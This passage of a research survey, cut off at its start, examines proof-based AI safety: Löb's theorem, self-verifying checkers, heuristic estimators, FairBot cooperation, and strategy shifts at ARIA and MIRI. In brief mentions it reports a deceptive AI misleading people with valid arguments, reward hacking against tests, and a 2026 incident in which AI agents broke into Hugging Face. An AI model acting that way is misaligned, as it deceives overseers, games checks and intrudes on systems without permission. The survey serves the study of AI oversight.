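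It may mean only that whatever the new checker accepts has a proof in the old theory, T. Suppose the old checker handles addition one step at a time, so that a proof of 2,417 + 3,586 = 6,003 takes thousands of lines, while the new one accepts any correct sum as a single line. T can prove that each such line expands into a proof the old checker would accept. T can therefore prove □φ, the statement that φ has a proof in T, for every φ the new checker accepts, and this doesn't require inferring φ from □φ within T. People who already believe that T is sound can make that inference themselves.

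Jared Davis's 2009 theorem prover Milawa improves itself this way. It starts with a checker for very elementary steps and moves through a series of checkers that accept larger steps. Before a new checker takes over, the current one checks a proof that everything the new one accepts can also be proved in elementary steps.

"Reliable" may instead mean that whatever the new checker accepts is true. If the new checker uses T, then T can't prove this if it is consistent, so the proof has to start from a stronger assumption. John Harrison faced this limit with HOL Light, a proof assistant he wrote with a kernel of about 400 lines. Its theory is a form of higher-order logic (HOL), in which a statement can be about all properties of numbers as well as all numbers. In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to prove its own theory consistent, but he had to add an axiom that a much larger infinite set exists.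 Without this axiom, he could prove only that a weaker theory, which doesn't assume any infinite set, is consistent.

Later projects extended such proofs from the theory to the running program. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof that covers its machine code. The part showing that Candle's theorems are true assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists, which Candle's own logic can't prove. Magnus Myreen and Davis used HOL, which is much stronger than Milawa's theory, to prove that Milawa prints only true statements.

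In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built the step from □φ to φ into a proof assistant for HOL. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, an infinite size so great that a set of that size yields a model of HOL. A model is a collection of objects for which all of HOL's axioms hold. Whatever HOL proves is true in this model, and their software also proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside. By assuming an endless series of ever larger cardinals, they could also implement a relative of parametric polymorphism for systems that replace themselves. Fallenstein and Soares also use a single large cardinal to show that every theory in the chain T, T+1, T+2 and so on is consistent, if the chain starts from the standard set theory ZFC.

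Designers who keep one checker permanently need none of this, because they have to judge its theory only once, from outside.

The drawback is that the theory can never grow. Some statements will remain unprovable, and others may have only proofs that are too long to use. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that moving to a stronger theory can make some proofs enormously shorter. An error in the checker would also remain until people found it. If only people could replace the checker, each upgrade would have to wait until they understood the new theory.

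### A fixed level in a learning system

In the same discussion with Demski, a commenter proposed a looser version of this idea for systems that learn. Researchers could assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes, while the AI it produces becomes very capable. This would avoid the difficulties of full self-improvement, and the commenter thought it might make desirable properties easier to prove or support with weaker arguments.

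Demski was more pessimistic, arguing that if designers don't know what algorithm the system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. The commenter answered that good enough guarantees for the whole system would also limit what such parts could do.

Demski's objection shows that protection depends on which component stays fixed. A fixed proof checker examines every output, so a hidden agent can act only through outputs that pass the check. A fixed learning algorithm adjusts the system but doesn't screen what the system does, so keeping it fixed gives no protection by itself. The guarantees the commenter hoped for would have to come from somewhere else.

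### Arguments weaker than proof

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for such guarantees in heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it. A proof checker returns no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. Given a statement and any number of arguments, their heuristic estimator would always return a best guess, which further arguments could change.

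The basic rule is to treat two events as independent if nothing is known about how they are related, and to multiply their probabilities. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. So x and x + 2 are both prime with probability of about 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. The same reasoning wrongly suggests infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but the estimate no longer holds once someone points out that one of two neighbouring numbers is always even.

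Suppose an AI system produces a harmful output only if twenty internal conditions hold at once, each with probability one half. If the conditions seem unrelated, the estimated probability of a harmful output is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If a further argument shows that two of them always agree, the estimate rises to about one in 500,000. Telling these probabilities apart by testing would take millions of runs, and the results wouldn't explain the difference. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in this kind of reasoning about neural networks, for which they expect formal proof to be impossible. A proof has to rule out every pattern that might make the estimate wrong. In their example of balls moving on a very large billiard table, a proof might have to rule out the balls coming to form something alive.

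The people who use an estimator are outside the system, and they have seen the arguments. But they can't ignore who supplied the arguments, as they could with a proof. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. A valid proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. A deceptive AI could therefore mislead people using only valid arguments. There is also no satisfactory estimator yet. The paper lists six properties that a good one should have, and Christiano and colleagues knew of none that had them all.

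A part of the paper labeled as speculation, which most readers are advised to skip, suggests that an estimator might be able to trust itself. If it learns that an argument for φ exists, it could raise its estimate for φ without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because the estimator doesn't have to accept "if there is an argument for φ, then φ" as a general truth. It only treats the argument's existence as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh.

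Such an estimator might conclude that ZFC is consistent. ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms, and it can prove that it can do this for every finite set. The estimator would take this as strong evidence that every finite set of the axioms is consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC would then be consistent. This resembles the coherent quantified belief that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted and that no consistent theory can have in its strict form.

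*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds a related requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. If its guesses are predictably 10 too low on average, it should already have added 10. The self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction* (2016) similarly shows that a logical inductor's present beliefs agree with its expected later ones. But a logical inductor relies on a kind of argument only after many observed successes, while a heuristic estimator is meant to respond to the argument itself.

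The system of probabilities that Christiano, Yudkowsky and others designed in 2013 avoids Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it still suffers from the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it trusts its later self to do it. They note that the paradox needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes. An estimator that trusts arguments it hasn't seen could have the same problem.

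### Inside or outside, seen or unseen

The table sorts the cases by both distinctions.

| Case | Use | What nobody has seen | Does Löb's theorem interfere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggester and verifier, ordinary action | Internal | Nothing | No |
| Gödel machine approving another | Internal | The successor's proofs | Yes |
| FairBot meeting FairBot | Internal | Nothing, once it acts | No, it helps |
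| PrudentBot meeting FairBot | Internal | Any proof FairBot might find | Yes, without a stronger theory |
| One permanent checker | External | Nothing | No |
| New checker, provability in T | External | Later proofs | No |
| New checker, truth | External | Later proofs | Yes, without a stronger theory |
| Heuristic estimator trusting itself | External | Later arguments | Perhaps not |

Both internal and external uses appear with and without the obstacle in the last column, so the distinction between them doesn't predict where it arises. Whether the relying party has the proof is a better predictor, because Löb's theorem interferes only where someone has to draw a conclusion about proofs that nobody has produced.

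The new checker for T is an exception that refines the rule. The old checker has not examined the new one's later proofs, but it only has to establish that they exist in T, and people supply the belief that T is sound. The obstacle arises when a reasoner has to conclude, within T, that whatever unexamined proofs in T establish is true, or at least consistent.

The distinction between inside and outside still matters because it determines who can block or correct a mistake. A Gödel machine that accepts a bad proof or works from a wrong utility function can rewrite itself without anyone else's agreement. With an outside checker, people choose the specification and the theory, and they can change either if they find it is wrong.

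## Whether the difference explains which research survived

Knowing whether a proof sits inside an agent's decisions or outside them doesn't reveal where Löb's theorem will interfere. The same distinction might still explain why some logic-based research shrank after neural networks took over AI, while other research grew. The answer depends partly on what it means for research to survive:

- Papers still appear. Someone has published on the topic in 2025 or 2026.
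- People and money are committed. Somebody earns at least part of a living from the work, or an organisation has a budget for it.
- Tools are in use. People rely on the results to do something else, such as releasing software or confirming a theorem.

Nine lines of work stood as follows in late 2026:

| Line of work | Use of proof | Papers | People and money | Tools in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
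| Tiling by proof | Internal | Very few, including a short post by Payor in 2025 | None known | None |
| Tiling by expected utility | None by the agent, but it grew out of internal use | Two from Demski's project | Demski, with grants, and a few students | None |
| Logical induction | Internal: proofs gradually settle the reasoner's bets | Still cited | Demski and students | None |
| Cooperation by Löb's theorem | Internal | Several | Small university groups | None |
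| Löb-safe logics | Internal | One in 2024, none known since | None known | None |
| AI-written mathematics with checked proofs | External | Hundreds of manuscripts | OpenAI, Anthropic, start-ups | Yes, mainly Lean |
| Verified AI-written code | External | Many | AI companies, start-ups, a British government agency | Yes, on a small scale |
| Safety proofs relative to a world model | External | Some | The same British agency, after cuts | Still being built |
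| Verification of network weights | External | Some | University teams, some with British government money | Only for small networks |

Cooperation by Löb's theorem is the most active of the internal lines of research. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) cites the FairBot papers, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses FairBot. Levine puts the subject first in his survey for mathematicians. Duclaux and colleagues connect it with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for each agent individually. The FairBot research is about when programs will cooperate in situations of that kind.

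The simplest explanation for the pattern in the table is that research that used logic to check AI from outside survived because a proof can be checked without knowing how the AI that wrote it works. When neural networks replaced hand-written reasoning, proof checkers still worked, but a theory of agents that decide by proving things no longer described the systems that companies were building.

How well this explanation fits depends on what counts as survival. Nearly all nine lines still produce papers, so there is hardly any difference to explain by that measure. Somebody earns money from all four external lines, but also from three of the five internal ones. The difference is clearest for tools, which exist for two of the external lines and none of the internal ones. Being external may therefore help research produce useful tools, but it doesn't guarantee it.

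Judging research by the tools it produced also favours work on checking AI from outside from the start. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that its theoretical work was meant to achieve "deconfusion", which means making people able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The work was never meant to give direct instructions for building a safe AI. Logical induction may have succeeded at deconfusion even though nobody runs a logical inductor.

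### ARIA's change of plan

The Safeguarded AI programme provides a better test, because all of its parts used proof to check AI from outside and they fared very differently. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, launched the £59 million programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the first version of the plan in February 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes its central component, a "gatekeeper" AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA hoped to combine scientific world models with proofs to offer the kind of numerical guarantees that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aircraft. It wanted to finish with a working demonstration in one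 field, and The Next Web (2024) mentions electricity grids and supply chains as candidates.

The programme had three areas. The scaffolding area would develop languages for world models and specifications, along with software to check proofs. The machine-learning area would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to train AI systems to do the modelling and proving. The applications area would try the results on real systems.

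In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, shortly before the deadline for applications. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months was more capable than he had expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default", whether or not ARIA paid for them. When he told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, one asked why they shouldn't stop right away, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

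ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding area, which it renamed "tooling". The tools, originally intended mainly for controlling physical systems, would now also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

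He also expected AI companies to train their models with the tools. A model rewarded when its programs pass tests may learn to pass them without solving the task, which is called reward hacking. Proofs are harder to cheat because they have to cover every case, although a model can still exploit gaps in the specification.

ARIA made another cut in 2026, dropping the planned second round of funding for physical applications and turning to cybersecurity. It let the existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. ARIA then invited teams to build and verify security-critical software, and other teams to attack it.

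The reasons for this second cut had little to do with proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the physical projects were meant to show a much safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. This plan made sense while developers might still keep dangerous models off the open market, but ARIA thinks events have disproved that idea. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Ammann sees cybersecurity as a good place to start because an earlier American programme, HACMS, had already put verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, and the software held up against expert attackers.

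ARIA stopped paying for AI provers because it expected others to build them, and gave up its plan for physical applications because the strategy behind it no longer seemed realistic. But it spent more on tools for writing and checking proofs. The position of the proof was the same in all three areas, so it can't explain these differences.

The weaker claim, that external use helps research to survive, could still be true. ARIA has kept its commitment to outside checks, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. But a prediction in 2024 that the programme's three parts would do well because they were external would have been wrong about two of them.

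### MIRI's changes of plan

Research on logic as a model of how an agent thinks depended heavily on one employer, MIRI. According to MIRI's 2024 mission and strategy update, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations, the theoretical research that includes tiling, was its main focus only from 2013 until 2017.

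MIRI then began looking for a new way to build AI. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers slightly to reduce its errors. In its 2018 update, MIRI argued that an AI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made it much more robust. The new projects looked for methods as widely useful as gradient descent but transparent from the beginning. They also required engineers and a lot of programming, whereas the earlier research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

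MIRI kept most of this work secret, so a lack of papers from these years doesn't show that research had stopped. In the same update, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled across a solution to the original tiling problem and said that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the search for transparent methods had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong, but he said progress had been too slow given how soon he thought very capable AI might arrive. The failure ended MIRI's main attempt to create the kind of AI that another agent could read and reason about. It was not a failure of proving agents, because the projects had already moved on from them.

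During 2023, MIRI's leaders decided to put most of their effort into policy and public communication because they no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. They hoped to persuade governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had not run out of money. MIRI (2024) reports that it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million each year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024.

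In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Yudkowsky and Soares increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results soon enough. The leadership considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

Demski was among those who lost their jobs. That August he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month, had no new funding and would continue to study tiling. He also said he was tired of secrecy, which he thought slowed research by cutting it off from outside comments. In November he wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on it. He thought this was partly because tiling results are still far from yielding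 practical advice and people expect powerful AI soon.

The work recovered a little after that. In *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026, Demski reports that he had four students in spring 2025 and that grants and donations cover his research for 2025 and 2026. He had also published a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. The first paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the second, any action has some chance of interfering with the agent's calculations, which is closer to a physical machine's situation. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, has a page, *Abram Demski*, showing that he still takes students.

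MIRI and ARIA both changed course because AI was advancing faster than they had expected. MIRI concluded that its theory, which people had to finish before a deadline, would come too late. ARIA concluded that AI systems would soon be able to do part of its work, so faster progress helped its method, which uses AI's own output.

### Four rival explanations

One rival explanation is that proofs became easy to find. Checkers existed for decades before external use took off, but few projects could supply as much labour as verifying seL4 took. If labour was the main barrier, growth should have followed the improvement in AI provers and appeared wherever a proof is useful, including in research about proving agents. Both have happened. AI agents wrote most of the machine-checked proofs in the study by Duclaux and colleagues.

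But AI's ability to write proofs can't explain why research on logic as a model of how an agent thinks declined. MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere in 2017, when AI systems could prove very little, and a tool that makes mathematics easier should have helped its theorists as much as anyone.

A better explanation for the decline is that nobody can read a trained network well enough to prove what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's builder begins by inspecting its successor's design and concluding that the successor acts only on proofs. A network has no passage of code to inspect for such a rule. Levine says that even the engineers who design these systems often can't follow their thinking except by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while working on a problem. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on such text. But the text records what a system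 wrote on one occasion, and the builder needs a conclusion about every action the successor might take. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

Designers could get around this by placing the network inside a shell of ordinary code, like the verifier in Fallenstein and Soares's agent, so the builder has to read only the shell. But the shell then checks the network from outside, exactly as an outside checker does with an AI, so using unreadable networks moves even designs with logic inside the agent toward external checks.

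On this account, proofs about another reasoner should survive wherever that reasoner is an ordinary program. Milawa's series of checkers and FairBots both fit. Duclaux and colleagues point out that people can often question a deployed AI model without seeing its weights, the numbers inside the network. They therefore also study programs that receive only a probability for each program their opponent might be.

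Unreadability also explains why verification of network weights hasn't produced tools for large language models. The position of the proof can't explain this, because verifying weights is an external use of logic. Someone verifying weights has the same difficulty as the builder, since they have to establish what a network does for a whole range of inputs.

ARIA's remaining work on networks tries to reduce this difficulty with certificates, which are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a network controls a heater, and x is the difference between the actual temperature and the desired one. If someone can show that every step reduces x² to at most a quarter of its previous value, the size of x at least halves each time and the temperature approaches its target. The proof has to examine only one step instead of the network's whole future. The function x² is a simple example of a Lyapunov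 function, and Ammann hopes that AI systems can find such functions for machines too complicated for people to analyse by hand. Someone still has to prove the claim for every x, so the method avoids only some of the work of reading the network.

Another explanation is commercial demand. Companies lose money when software fails, so they may pay for proofs that it is correct, while nobody sells products that depend on solving the Löbian obstacle. If buyers decide which research survives, research should do best where failures are expensive. The start-ups that verify code fit this pattern, and so does ARIA's turn to cybersecurity, although ARIA spends public money and isn't a buyer in the usual sense.

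Mathematics fits less well. Hardly anyone would pay for a proof about prime numbers, but checked AI-written mathematics has grown very quickly. AI companies gain publicity from it, and perhaps better models. ARIA's second round of physical applications also didn't survive, even though it had potential customers. One of its teams had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and was already working with industrial partners. Ammann estimates the benefits in fields like this at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

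Research on how an agent thinks may have moved from formal logic to probability theory. Demski says researchers first studied tiling in formal logic because logic had good tools for self-reference and probability theory didn't. Researchers at MIRI then developed such tools for probability theory, including reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the oracle.

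Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's chance of printing 1 is above one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always returns yes, the program never prints 1, and if it always returns no, the program always does. The oracle avoids the contradiction by returning yes at random half the time. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the definition allows either answer. However, the oracle can look ahead to the result of any computation, which no real machine can do. Demski notes that an agent with an oracle can foresee what its successor will do, so the method doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

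The same questions and some of the same people turn up in probability and learning theory, as they should if the problem moved in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies a predictor that relies on an oracle whose answers must match what the predictor computes, and proves that such a pair exists. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites both reflective oracles and logical induction. An earlier version of Demski's course, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

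The timing also fits this explanation. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists sixteen posts, six of them from 2013 to 2015. The next two, from 2018, are about logical inductors and probabilistic tiling. Demski now thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the whole system than to prove that every action is safe.

Vanessa Kosoy's research is the oddest case, because a programme for external proofs now funds work that grew out of the internal research. In 2020 MIRI named infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, as some of its most interesting public work. It describes how an agent can reason when all of its hypotheses about the world may be false. Kosoy saw it as a way to apply learning theory to many problems that had seemed out of reach, including how an agent reasons about itself. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages now include her project on learning-theoretic AI safety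 in their list of funded teams.

This explanation is also limited, because research on cooperation by Löb's theorem has stayed within logic, and Demski's difficulty in finding colleagues suggests that many people who worked on tiling left the subject instead of taking it to another field.

### Observations that could separate them

Several of these explanations can be true together, since the decline of some lines of research and the growth of others are separate events. Neural networks that people cannot read and the move to probability help explain the decline, while easily produced proofs and paying customers help explain the growth. Only one explanation tries to account for both, namely whether the proof is part of the agent's reasoning or an outside check on it. That makes it attractive but also easier to refute.

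Better methods for reading neural networks would help test why some research survived and some did not. If unreadable networks stopped research on agents that reason by proof, some of that research should return once a builder can establish how its successor decides. If probability theory is a better approach, researchers should keep using it even when networks become readable. If what matters is whether the proof is done inside the agent or outside it, outside checks should keep their advantage whether or not networks become readable.

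If proofs became still cheaper, the effect would show whether cost or lack of demand had limited verification. If cost was the barrier, people should start verifying things that nobody pays extra for, such as hobby software and minor results in mathematics. If demand matters more, verification should stay concentrated in fields like banking and defence even when a proof costs almost nothing. Evidence from mathematics already supports the cost explanation, but only weakly, because a few AI companies produce most of the results and could change their priorities.

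Researchers could also use AI provers on the internal problems. If easier proofs soon lead to progress on tiling, a shortage of mathematical labour was holding the subject back more than MIRI thought. If researchers can prove any lemma they like and still don't know which theorem to aim for, the obstacle is something other than labour. Demski expects that new ideas will be needed, and he says they require philosophical skill as well as mathematics.

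Nine lines of work is a very small sample for testing any of this. If chance alone had determined which two of the nine produced tools now in use, the probability that both were external would be one in six. Splitting verified code into two rows, one for ordinary programs and one for security protocols, would lower that probability to one in twelve, even though the research itself would be the same. The lines also influence one another. The same AI companies work on mathematics and code, ARIA pays for parts of three external lines, and Demski did much of the work in two internal ones. A few people made the decisions at MIRI and ARIA, and different people might have decided otherwise.

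The categories are also a problem, because anyone who draws them up now already knows how the research turned out. Tiling by expected utility is listed as an internal line because of its history, although its agents don't use proofs. Calling it a new subject instead would make the internal lines look weaker than they do in the table. A fairer test would start from a list made before the outcome was known, such as every logic-based alignment project with funding in 2015. Someone who didn't know what became of the projects would sort them into internal and external before anyone counted the survivors.
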